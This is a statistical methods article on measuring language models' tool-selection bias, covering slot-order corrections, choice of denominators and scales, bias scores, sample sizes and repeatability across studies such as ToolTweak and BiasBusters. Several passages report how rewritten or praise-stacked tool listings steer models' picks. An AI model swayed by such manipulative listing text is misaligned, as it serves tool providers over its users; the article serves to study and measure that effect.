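Slot preference may have lowered the measured pull of sales-heavy listings in Wang's exploratory trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked these listings over neutral ones in about 68% of trials overall, but in 89% in the two domains where it showed little slot preference. Wang selected those domains after seeing the data, and their listings may also have been more persuasive, so slot preference may not explain the whole difference.

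Estimating b requires varying the order in some way. Two tools shown in only one order give a single rate, which isn't enough to work out both the difference in strength and the slot effect. Cai and colleagues prove that three tools can be enough, even if each pair appears in only one order. For example, A could be listed before B, B before C, and A before C. Each pair's log-odds then include b once, so adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves b. This works only if the differences in strength add up exactly as the model assumes, and three rates are too few to test that. Running each pair in both orders gives an estimate of b without that assumption.

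An order term is most useful when the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues used language models' verdicts to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. When only 5% of the comparisons had their order swapped, a pooled model without an order term made markedly worse predictions, while the predictions of models with one remained stable. Their formula uses the same order term, b, for all of a judge's comparisons, and Wang's data show that this can be wrong for tools.

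### When one order correction is not enough

The formula has two unknowns, so it can fit any two rates perfectly, including nano's. Testing it requires a second condition. If b is the same with and without praise, praise should multiply the target's odds by the same factor in both slots.

| GPT-5.4-nano | Target first | Target second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise | 76% | 29% | 53% |
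| Stacked praise | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Odds ratio for praise | 5 | 130 | 23 |

An odds ratio of 5 would have raised the rate in the second slot from 29% to about 67%, far below the 98% that Wang measured. The figure of 130 is imprecise because it depends on the few trials in which nano did not pick a praised tool in the second slot. Still, sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference between 5 and 130. The pooled ratio of 23 is not a good estimate for either slot. For mini, the published rates imply odds ratios of about 8 in the first slot and 52 in the second, compared with a pooled ratio of 10.

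Praise also reversed nano's order gap. The target did much better in the first slot without praise, but slightly better in the second with stacked praise. In the sealed domains, the praised target received 75% of the picks when it was first and 100% when it was second. A fixed b always favours the same slot, so it cannot produce this reversal.

In Wang's other conditions, nano's order gap was 72 points with identical listings, 47 with equivalent but differently worded ones, and zero when one tool did not cover the region or language the request needed. These results suggest that nano picks by list position when the listings give it little reason to prefer one tool.

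Another condition does not fit that explanation. When one tool's numeric limit was too low for the task and its description contained stacked praise, nano picked the capable tool roughly 13% of the time when it was first and 85% when it was second, a gap of about 71 points. The slot effect was as large as it was between identical tools, but in the opposite direction, even though nano evidently had information that favoured the capable tool. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the praise reduced the gap to 20 points. Wang's trials do not establish why praise and the second slot interact this way.

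Blankenstein and colleagues also found that position mattered more when no tool dominated. Some of this pattern follows arithmetically from rotating the tools through the five slots. A tool that wins in every order is picked equally often from each slot, so position appears to have no influence. If the model always picks the first slot, each tool wins once per request, so the tools appear equally attractive.

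An order correction measured on identical twins may therefore be wrong for other listings. For nano, the twins give a b of about 1.8, while the equivalent listings without praise give 1.02. Using the larger value would overstate the slot's effect on those listings, and for listings with stacked praise it would have the wrong sign. A single b is reasonable when the odds ratios agree across slots within their margins of error. If they differ, the analyst needs to let the listing's effect depend on the slot and report each slot's rate separately.

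The balanced average is still valid when a single b does not fit. If a registry gives nano the two listings in random order, the praised tool's expected share of the picks is 96%, whatever causes the order effect. If the registry always lists the tools in the same order, the rate for the tool's actual slot applies instead. In Wang's trials, a praised tool in the second slot received 98% of nano's picks, while a plain tool in the first slot received 76% against another plain tool. For mini, the corresponding rates were 82% and 86%, too close to tell apart, so stacked praise roughly made up for being listed second.

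## How are picks turned into comparable rates?

Once the order is balanced, an experimenter has a count of picks for each tool. The experimenter must then choose a denominator to turn the counts into rates, and a scale to compare results across models and lists. Either choice can change how large an effect looks, and sometimes which tool appears to be ahead.

### Choosing the denominator

Under forced choice, every trial has one pick, so a tool's selection rate is its picks divided by the number of trials. When the model can call no tool or several, the experimenter can divide by all trials, trials with a call, trials with a correct call, or trials in which the model called exactly one tool.

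This choice can matter a lot when the model is allowed to call both tools, as it was in Faghih and colleagues' tests. In the GPT-4.1 comparison described earlier, the model correctly used the edited copy in 55.0% of cases, the original in 46.5% and at least one of them in 78.7%. It therefore correctly used both in about 22.8% of cases, only the edited copy in 32.2% and only the original in 23.7%.

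| Denominator | Edited copy | Original | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 55.0% | 46.5% | 1.18 |
| Cases with at least one correct call | 69.9% | 59.1% | 1.18 |
| All correct uses of either tool | 54.2% | 45.8% | 1.18 |
| Cases with exactly one tool used correctly | 57.6% | 42.4% | 1.36 |

The first three ratios are the same because each row divides both counts by a common number. The last row leaves out the double calls, which add equally to both counts and so pull the ratio towards 1. A provider who earns money per call would care about the 1.18, since double calls pay too. The 1.36 is the better measure of what the model does when it calls only one tool. These overlaps are accurate only to about a percentage point. For another edit, the published rate for calling the edited copy alone (79.7%) is higher than the rate for calling at least one of the two (78.7%), which is impossible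 if both describe the same cases.

Another rule is to count only the first call in each trial. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how changes to a tool's listing affect its selection rate, used this rule because some of the models it tested could not make several calls at once. For GPT-4.1, each trial in which the model called both copies would count only for the copy it called first. The published rates do not show which copy that was. The ratio would be 2.3 if it was always the edited copy, and 0.69, with the original ahead, if it was always the original.

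Missing calls lower the average selection rate. Sneh and colleagues used ten groups of five tools, tested each tool on 100 requests, and counted a failed call as a non-pick. If every trial ended in one pick, the five rates in a group would average 20%, however uneven they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 18.9% with the original listings, which adds up to 94.5% across five tools, so roughly 5% of its trials ended without a usable call to any of them. Random variation between runs can also push the average slightly above 20%, as it did for DeepSeek.

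Calls may fail more often for some tools than for others. Sneh and colleagues report that Gemini had more trouble producing calls in a task whose tools had long, complicated inputs. A rate over all trials therefore depends on both which tool a model picks and whether it can call that tool. Dropping the failed trials does not fully separate the two, because the model may have been trying to use the complicated tool in those trials. If a study reports the number of failures in each condition, readers can at least see how much the failures could have changed the result.

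### One result on several scales

In *ToolTweak*, for example, DeepSeek selected the target tool from lists of five at an average rate of 20.2% with its original listing and 81.6% with a changed one. The second figure is probably a little high because it averages each tool's best result from several versions of its listing. In the table below, p is the selection rate and K is the number of tools.

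| Scale | Formula | Original listing | Changed listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | p | 20.2% | 81.6% |
| Points above chance | p − 1/K | 0.2 | 61.6 |
| Multiple of chance | p × K | 1.01 | 4.08 |
| Chance-adjusted score | (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Odds | p / (1 − p) | 0.25 | 4.43 |
| Odds relative to chance | (K − 1) × p / (1 − p) | 1.01 | 17.7 |

The change can also be expressed as a difference of 61.4 points, a ratio of rates of 4.0, or an odds ratio of 17.5. The ratio of rates means that the target got four times as many calls. The odds ratio means that the number of picks per non-pick rose by a factor of 17.5. The number of calls could not have risen that much, because the target started with a fifth of them. Both ratios come from averages over 50 tools, some of which may have started far from 20%, so they may not describe a typical tool.

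Studies also use percentage points for different quantities. In Wang's exploratory trials, o4-mini's preference for sales-heavy listings was 42 points above an even split, so it picked them in 92% of trials. In the simulated shop of Cherep and colleagues, o4-mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81.2 points. This must be the gap between the two products' rates, because a rate in a pair can be at most 50 points from an even split. If the two rates add up to 100%, they are about 91% and 9%, so this preference is almost as strong as the one in Wang's trials, although the reported number is nearly double. Wang's preregistered study uses points for a third quantity, the difference in one tool's rate between two conditions.

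The scale can also change which of two effects looks larger. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it raised its share from 6.2% to 17.8%. In *ToolTweak*, the changed listings raised the target's rate with Llama 3.1 from 19.8% to 34.0%. The *ToolTweak* gain is larger in percentage points (14.2 against 11.6) but smaller as an odds ratio (2.1 against 3.3).

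Researchers on AI shopping use both kinds of scale. Cherep and colleagues report their main effects in percentage points, from linear probability models, which assume that a feature adds the same number of points whatever the starting rate. They check these with logit models, which assume that the feature multiplies the odds by a constant factor. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fits a conditional logit model, which scores every product on its attributes and converts the scores into each product's share of the picks. It also reports that rewriting a product's description raised its market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 points, depending on the shopping agent. Six points would more than double the sales of a product with a 5% share but add only 12% to those of a product with a 50% share.

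### Comparing lists of different lengths

A 50% share equals chance in a pair but is two and a half times the 20% expected by chance in a list of five, so raw shares from lists of different lengths are not comparable. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) uses the term "complete chance correction" for scores that give every random classifier the same result, however many classes there are. Points above chance and multiples of chance have this property for random picks, which score 0 points above chance and 1 times chance in a list of any length.

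Comparing selection rates with chance gives chance-level picking the same score for any list length, but the maximum score still depends on how many tools are listed. A tool that wins every trial scores 50 percentage points above chance in a pair and 80 in a list of five, or 2 and 5 times chance. DeepSeek's multiple of 4.08 would therefore be impossible in a pair.

This dependence is sometimes desirable. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) studies the search step that draws up the short list, and scores it against a random list of the same length. In a registry of 370 tools, a method that showed seven tools on average included the right one 90.3% of the time, and a fixed list of 50 included it 90.8% of the time. A random list would include a given tool about 2% of the time with seven places and 14% with 50. The first method therefore scores about 48 times chance and the fixed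 list about seven times, because the first method shows the model far fewer tools.

A score with a fixed maximum is more useful for comparing picks. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses the chance-adjusted score because its questions have different numbers of answer options. Random picks average 0 and a perfect record scores 1 for any number of options. The minimum still depends on the number of options, so a tool that the model never picks scores −1 in a pair and −0.25 in a list of five.

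Odds relative to chance equal the target's picks divided by the average picks of its rivals. In any list, they range from zero to infinity, and they equal 1 when the target is picked at the chance share. In DeepSeek's case, the four rivals shared 18.4% of trials, an average of 4.6% each, so the target's 81.6% gives odds of 17.7 relative to chance.

When converted to shares in a pair, these two scales match at chance and at a perfect record but differ in between. DeepSeek's chance-adjusted score of 0.77 corresponds to a share of 88.5%, while its odds of 17.7 relative to chance correspond to 94.7%. Only further trials could show which figure is closer to what the model would do with a single rival.

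### Rates near 0% and 100%

Ratios become unstable when the starting rate is close to zero. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model on text about one service, the model's rate of picking that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which they describe as a more than twentyfold gain. The 0.6% is three picks in 500 runs. With two picks the gain would have been 32-fold, and with four it would have been 16-fold, while the difference would have stayed near 12 percentage points. The ratio also doesn't show that the service remained well below its 20% chance share.

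Scales that divide by the room left for improvement can make small gains look large when a tool's rate is already close to 100%. Sneh and colleagues report a normalised improvement, the rise in a tool's rate divided by the largest rise possible. DeepSeek's average rates show a rise of 61.4 points out of a possible 79.8, or 77%. This measure is fairer than raw points to a tool that already had most of the picks, but a rise from 98% to 99% scores 50%, the same as a rise from 20% to 60%. Sneh and colleagues leave out tools that start at 100% because their rates cannot rise.

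Odds are zero for a tool that is never picked and infinite for one that is always picked, so analysts often add 0.5 to the counts of picks and non-picks. A tool that wins 20 out of 20 trials then has odds of 41, and one that wins 100 out of 100 has odds of 201, so the result depends on how many trials the experimenter ran. The raw counts are more informative in such cases.

### Scores for the whole list

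The scales so far describe one tool. To describe how unevenly a model spreads its picks over a whole list, Blankenstein and colleagues use the total variation distance from an even split:

distance = ½ × the sum over all tools of |tool's share − 1/K|

Suppose five tools receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the picks. Their differences from an equal share of 20% are 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 80. Half of that total gives a distance of 0.40, so 40% of the picks would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The total is halved because each move corrects two shares, one too high and one too low.

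Missing calls can distort this score. If a model makes no call in 10% of trials and splits the rest evenly among five tools, it picks each tool in 18% of all trials, and the formula gives 0.05 even though the model favours none of them. Dividing each tool's picks by the number of trials with a pick, rather than by all trials, gives a score of zero.

The highest possible distance for a list of K tools is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.8 for a list of five, so scores from lists of different lengths need rescaling. Blankenstein and colleagues divided each score by this maximum when they gave one Qwen model two, three or four of the five sentiment-analysis tools. The rescaled score did not rise or fall steadily with the length of the list. With two tools, it varied greatly depending on which two the model was given.

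Sneh and colleagues use a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The formula in *ToolTweak* omits the factor of ½ on each of its two terms, so its maximum would be 2 instead of the stated 1. Sneh and colleagues chose this measure partly because it still works when a model never picks some tools or calls one that does not exist. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can become infinite in such cases.

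They calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence in two ways. The first compares the picks with a distribution in which the target gets every pick. The result depends only on the target's share, so it adds no information to the selection rate. DeepSeek's average rates of 20.2% and 81.6% give divergences of about 0.61 and 0.10. The second compares the picks with an even split, and it adds information because it depends on how the picks are spread over all the tools. For example, shares of 40%, 40% and three of 6.7% have the same total variation distance as the earlier example, 0.40. Their divergence from an even split is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the earlier shares, where one tool dominates and another gets nothing. The maximum divergence from an even split also depends on the number of tools, and is about 0.31 for a pair and 0.61 for a list of five.

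Total variation distance is easier to explain, and it can also measure how far picks move between two conditions. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the descriptions and the explanations of inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks shifted by 0.45 on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted them by 0.34. Scrambling made the picks less even, while swapping made them much more even, so a large shift doesn't show whether the picks became more or less even.

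### Testing the BiasBusters average

Blankenstein and colleagues calculate two scores, each the total variation distance from an even split. The tool score uses each tool's share of the picks, and the position score uses each slot's share. The researchers average the two into one bias score per model. The table gives the means over all ten groups.

| Model | Tool score | Position score | Average |
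|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The separate scores show that every model departed substantially from an even split, but their average is much harder to interpret. Over a full rotation of five tools, a model that always picks the first slot has a tool score of 0 and a position score of 0.8, and the scores are reversed for a model that always picks the same tool. Both models average 0.4, but a registry that shuffled the list would even out only the first model's calls. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that random ordering can reduce position bias, whereas tool bias needs a deeper remedy.

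A model that always picks one particular tool on some requests and always the first slot on the others also averages 0.4, because a larger share of the first kind of request raises the tool score by exactly as much as it lowers the position score. This may partly explain why six of the seven models average between 0.33 and 0.38, while their position scores range from 0.31 to 0.50.

Qwen3 235B has the lowest average, but it may not choose more evenly than the other models on any given request. Suppose a model always picks tool A on half the requests in a group and always picks tool B on the other half. Its tool score is 0.6, its position score is 0 and its average is 0.3, even though every pick is predictable. The picks may also be sensible, if A suits some requests better and B suits others.

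Blankenstein and colleagues take averages of 0.3 to 0.4 to mean that roughly 30–40% of picks would have to change for selection to be fair. This is true of a tool score or a position score alone, but not of their average. DeepSeek's position score is 0.504, so at least half of its picks would have to change to spread them evenly across positions, and evening out the tools as well could take more.

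Averaging the tool and position scores does no harm when both move the same way. The proposed remedy, drawing at random among the suitable tools, lowered the tool score from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position score from 0.422 to 0.079. Even then, the separate scores are more useful because they show that more of the tool bias than of the position bias remained. Neither score is likely to reach exactly zero, since random variation makes some shares too high and others too low, and both deviations add to the score.

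### When is an even split the right baseline?

Chance shares and distances from uniform both compare a tool's rate with an even split. The effect of changing a listing is better measured against the same tool's rate before the change. Wang and colleagues reported a 260% increase by comparing the 72% share of their rewritten descriptions with 20%, which they calculated from the number of tools rather than measured in trials with the original descriptions. If the servers they chose to rewrite already had 50% of the picks on average, the increase would be 44%. The rewritten server got between 65% and 81% of the picks in all ten groups, and it is unlikely that all ten started so high. The new descriptions therefore almost certainly helped, but the size of the gain is unknown.

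Sneh and colleagues measured the original rates. The averages were about 20%, but this does not show that the models picked evenly. Each of the five tools in a group took a turn as the target, so a model that gave every call to a single tool would have had the same average.

An even split makes more sense as a standard of fairness between providers. Blankenstein and colleagues found that some tools received up to ten times as many picks as others that do the same job, and where providers charge per request, their income would differ by the same factor. Applying this standard still requires choosing whether to split calls evenly between tools or between providers. If one provider lists two near-copies of its tool and three other providers list one tool each, an even split between tools gives the first provider 40% of the calls, compared with 25% under an even split between providers.

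An even split has no value in itself to a user. If one of two tools succeeds 95% of the time and the other 80%, a model that always calls the first serves the user best, but it gets the worst possible tool score. Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, so their scores measure bias only to the extent that the tools are equally useful.

Dividing one by the number of tools gives the wrong reference when some tools on the list cannot do the job. Blankenstein and colleagues tested their remedy on lists of eight tools, of which between two and five could handle the request. The chance share in such a list is 12.5%, but an even split among the suitable tools would give each of them between 20% and 50%, and the rest 0%.

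## How many trials does a stable estimate need?

A model that picks the target in 30 of 40 trials has a selection rate of 75%, but another 40 trials might well produce 27 picks or 33. This variation depends on the number of trials and on whether they are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Trials that share a request are usually not independent, and 500 of them may provide no more information than 140 independent ones.

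### Independent trials

For n independent trials and a true selection rate p, the standard error gives the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 30 picks in 40 trials, the standard error is about 6.8 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate of 75%, from 62% to 88%. If an experimenter repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

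This interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, is more reliable. It contains every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that true rate and not from the measured one. For k picks in n trials, it is:

(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

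For 30 picks in 40 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%. The next table gives the approximate number of independent trials needed for several margins of error. A rate of 20% is what each tool in a list of five would get by chance.

| 95% margin | Rate near 50% | Rate near 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 61 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 683 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 |

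Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

Comparing two conditions, such as a listing with and without praise, takes more trials because both rates are uncertain. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For true rates p₁ and p₂ and a 5% significance level, the formula is:

trials per condition = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

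The 7.85 is the square of 2.80, which adds 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

| True rates | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 |

Testing a single rate against the chance share takes fewer trials than comparing two measured rates, because the chance share has no sampling error. About 194 trials are enough to distinguish a true rate of 60% from an even split.

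### When the model always picks the same tool

If the model picks the target in 40 trials out of 40, the simple interval has zero width, even though the true rate may be lower than 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. A tool with a true rate of 91% would win 40 trials in a row about 2% of the time. Wang had several such results in exploratory trials with real products, and reported them as 50 percentage points above an even split, with a range of 41 to 50. Showing by this method that a rate exceeds 99% would take 381 wins in a row.

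Like the simple interval, a bootstrap interval has zero width when every result is the same. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the study's own results, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each one to see how much it varies. In that case every new sample is the same too, so the estimate never varies. Wang, who used the bootstrap for the preregistered trials, labels these cases "ceiling" and warns that their intervals do not express uncertainty.

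A difference can also be hard to detect when the starting rate is already near 100%. In one exploratory test, DeepSeek-V3 picked a tool in 97% of trials when the tool's description contained only superlatives and vague benefits. Adding invented statistics and endorsements could raise that rate by at most three points, so the test could hardly show whether they had any effect. A stronger rival, such as one whose listing also contains praise, would lower the starting rate and leave room for a change in either direction.

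### More requests or more repeats?

A model that receives the same request five times will tend to give similar answers, because the same wording favours the same tool each time. Let Q be the number of requests and R the number of times the experimenter repeats each one. The variance of the average rate, which is its standard error squared, then has two parts:

variance = between-request variance / Q + within-request variance / (Q × R)

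The between-request variance measures how much the model's underlying rate varies from one request to another. The within-request variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the requests, and measures the chance variation between repeats of the same request. Repeating each request more times reduces only the second part of the formula, whereas adding requests reduces both.

Suppose a model picks the target 90% of the time on half of all requests and 10% of the time on the other half. Its overall rate is 50%. Each request's rate is 40 percentage points from that average, so the between-request variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The within-request variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

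| Requests | Repeats of each | Trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | ±17.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±7.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.4 points |

Five hundred trials can give a margin of error of 4 points or 18, depending on how the experimenter divides them between requests and repeats. With 100 requests, increasing the repeats of each from one to a hundred narrows the margin by only about two points. Five repeats of 100 requests give a margin of ±8.3 points, about the same as 140 independent trials would. An experimenter who treated them as 500 independent trials would report ±4.4 points.

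These margins apply if the requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, such as a provider's future traffic. For only the 100 requests in the study, variation between requests no longer contributes, and the margin for five repeats is ±2.6 points. Treating the 500 trials as independent therefore gives a margin that is too narrow for the wider set of requests and too wide for the 100 in the study.

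The analyst can get the right standard error for new requests without estimating the two variances by averaging the picks for each request, taking the standard deviation of those averages and dividing it by √Q.

The same calculation accounts for list order. Two orders of one request are not independent trials, and their dependence can make the average more stable. If a model always picks the first slot, the balanced rate is 50% in every study, with no sampling error. For GPT-5.4-nano without praise, order may have determined the choice in anywhere from 47% to 95% of the requests. Treating the two orders as independent trials would make the interval more than three times as wide as it should be at 95%, but about 3% too narrow at 47%.

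### How much repetition has helped elsewhere

Two studies from 2026 measured the value of repeated runs, though neither concerns tool choice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. They estimated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The gain is small because, about 80% of the time, a model passed a given problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Treating every run as independent made the intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

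The invented example has a similar limit: repeats could narrow its margin by at most 20%. The limit for a real tool trial could be quite different. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and many of their problems were either easy or too hard for the models. Repeats would help more at a higher temperature, or on requests where the model is close to undecided. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because a single run cannot separate the two variances.

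Their formula for the best number of repeats also takes cost into account:

R = √(within-request variance / between-request variance × cost of a new request / cost of one run)

In the invented example, the square root of the variance ratio is 0.75, so three repeats would be best if a new request cost 16 times as much as a run. A request written and checked by hand may well cost that much, but one generated automatically from a template will not.

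The other study, *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), measures how often AI search engines mention a brand. The researchers sent the same questions to four engines up to ten times. For a single brand and question, they report a standard error of 37 percentage points after one run and 8.1 after seven, and they advise at least seven runs per question per day.

An estimate from seven runs is less precise than that figure suggests. The study calculated its standard errors by drawing smaller samples, without replacement, from the same ten runs. Any two samples of seven share most of their results, and all samples of ten would be identical. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that fresh runs would vary more. Dividing 37 by √7 gives a standard error of about 14 points for seven independent runs, or a 95% margin of about ±27. Meeting the study's criterion of a standard error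 below 10 points would take about 14 runs.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of subsampling in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They caution that the interval must shrink to zero when the sample reaches the size of the pool. They asked models to state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. The most likely destinations settled after a few repeats, while unlikely ones kept appearing in later repeats. Similarly, a study of a long tool list may find the favourite quickly and still have poor estimates for tools the model seldom picks.

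### What the error bars in tool-choice studies cover

Blankenstein and colleagues carried out their 500 runs per group of tools three times for each model. The standard deviation of the tool score across the three sets of runs was between 0.002 and 0.022, depending on the model. The scores were very repeatable on the same requests and tools, but this spread does not measure how much they would change with new ones. With only three sets, the estimate of the spread is also rough, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed value.

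Results varied far more between groups of tools. In the scrambling test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks shifted by 0.45 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across the ten groups. If the groups are a fair sample of the kinds of tool on offer, the 95% interval for the average shift is roughly 0.3 to 0.6. More runs of the same ten groups would hardly narrow the interval.

In Wang's 1,124 exploratory trials, models chose the sales-heavy listing 33 percentage points more often than an even split would give. Treating the trials as independent gave an interval of 31 to 35 points, while resampling whole domains with the bootstrap gave 24 to 40, about the width that 84 independent trials would produce. Even the wider interval is rough, because it rests on only five domains. Wang also chose those domains because earlier trials had shown large effects there, and no interval corrects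 for that.

Wang computed intervals for the preregistered trials by resampling the 20 variants of the listings within each domain, so the intervals apply to other variants of the same kinds of task, not to new kinds. For most effects, Wang also reports the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 times the bootstrap standard error. For a single kind of praise, this minimum was 8 to 9 points for GPT-5.4-nano on the development domains and 13 to 15 for GPT-5.4-mini, which ran on fewer of them. On the sealed domains, it was 16 to 26 points.

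No single kind of praise had a significant effect on the sealed domains, but the study's sensitivity was so low that this is weak evidence that single kinds have no effect there. Superlatives raised nano's rate by an estimated 17 points, and the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Once the data are in, the interval is more informative than the detectable effect. Praise that invokes experts changed nano's rate on the sealed domains by an estimated −4 points, with an interval from −17 to +9. An effect much above 9 points is therefore unlikely in those domains, even though the study could not reliably have detected a 15-point effect.

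Testing several effects also increases the risk of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant. Wang corrected the p-values for the five tests of praise with Holm's method. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if praise had no effect. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. On the development domains, nano's intervals for expert endorsement and for promised outcomes just excluded zero. After correction, both p-values were 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

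### Why a fair model scores above zero

Chance alone keeps the total variation distance from an even split above zero, and the effect is largest in small samples.

Suppose a model picks uniformly at random among five tools in 50 trials. The standard error of each tool's share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 0.057. On average, a normally distributed error is 0.80 standard errors in size, ignoring its sign, so each share will typically be off by 0.045. Adding up five such deviations and halving the total gives a score of about 0.11 for a perfectly uniform model. For K tools and n independent trials, the expected score is approximately:

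√((K − 1) / (2πn))

With five tools, this gives 0.036 for 500 trials and 0.021 for 1,500. Averaging the scores from three runs of 500 leaves the expected value at 0.036, because each score is already too high. Pooling the picks from all three runs before computing the score would lower it to 0.021.

The expected score also rises when trials share requests. A model might pick each of the five tools for a fifth of all possible requests, and make the same pick in every order of a given request. Five orders of 100 requests would then count as only 100 independent trials, and the expected score would be 0.08.

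The problem is smaller for a model with strong preferences. If one tool's true share is 60%, sampling error raises the score in some studies and lowers it in others, so the errors largely cancel. Small samples therefore understate the difference between models, because they make nearly even models look worse but hardly affect very uneven ones. Blankenstein and colleagues reported a tool score of 0.108 after their remedy, with 500 runs per group. Uniform picks would produce a score one third as large, so most of the remaining unevenness was probably real.

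### Temperature 0 and silent updates

If a model at temperature 0 always gave the same reply to the same prompt, the within-request variance would be zero and repeating a prompt would add no information. Wang therefore sent each prompt once and used the budget for different prompts.

Wang's data can also be used to check repeatability. Two parts of the study gave nano the same requests and tool descriptions in separate calls, in four applications where one tool's numeric limit was too low. Nano picked the inadequate tool in 81 of 160 trials both times, and Wang reports that the results "agree to the trial". However, the percentages for each application, converted into counts, are inconsistent with that claim.

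| Application | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| File management | 32 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Web search | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Calendar booking | 14 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Email sending | 8 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The differences cancel in the total, but at least 14 picks must have changed. Either nano was not fully repeatable at temperature 0, or something outside the descriptions, such as the tool names, differed between the two sets. Sending a few dozen identical prompts twice would show how much of the variation comes from the model.

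A model can also change during a study, as DeepSeek's did while Blankenstein and colleagues were testing it. Repeating a study at different times can reveal such an update, but only if someone checks how much the runs differ before averaging them.

A model update distorts the results more when it falls between two conditions. If an experimenter runs the plain listings on Monday and the praised ones on Tuesday, the effect of an update on Monday night will look like an effect of praise. Running the conditions in random order spreads the change across both. It is better still to use a dated model version, where the provider offers one, or to send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study to check whether the model has changed.

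Repeated answers can vary about as much within a day as from one day to the next. Schulte and colleagues compared the websites that AI search engines cited in two answers to the same question. The overlap, the number of sites cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either, averaged 32–43% for answers within 24 hours of each other and 34–42% for answers on consecutive days.

### Reading choice probabilities from tokens

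A count of picks leaves out the probabilities the software uses to draw each token. Some interfaces return these probabilities as logarithms. When the model is about to name a tool, the experimenter can take the probability of the first token of each tool's name and divide it by the sum of these probabilities across all the tools.

In the Lisbon trial, for example, the first token of calder_forecast might have a probability of 0.73 and the first token of norvane_forecast 0.24, with the remaining 0.03 going to tokens that begin neither name. The target's share is 0.73/0.97, or about 75%. One call gives that figure, whereas an ordinary trial would record only a 1 or a 0.

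Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that the average of these token probabilities over many runs equals the long-run rate of picks, provided the software samples at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. This average also varies less than the average of the picks, unless the model is certain each time. They had GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 different prices. To estimate the effect of price to within 10% with 95% confidence, they needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with picks. For a 5% tolerance, they needed 16 and 383. With the newer GPT-5.2, picks required about six times as many runs as token probabilities.

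Token probabilities may save much less in a tool trial, because they remove the chance variation within a request but not the differences between requests. In the invented example with 100 requests and one call per request, they would narrow the margin from ±9.8 points to ±7.8. The large savings in the nappy study came from measuring the same 16 prompts more precisely. An experimenter who wants the exact rate for a few particular requests would benefit similarly.

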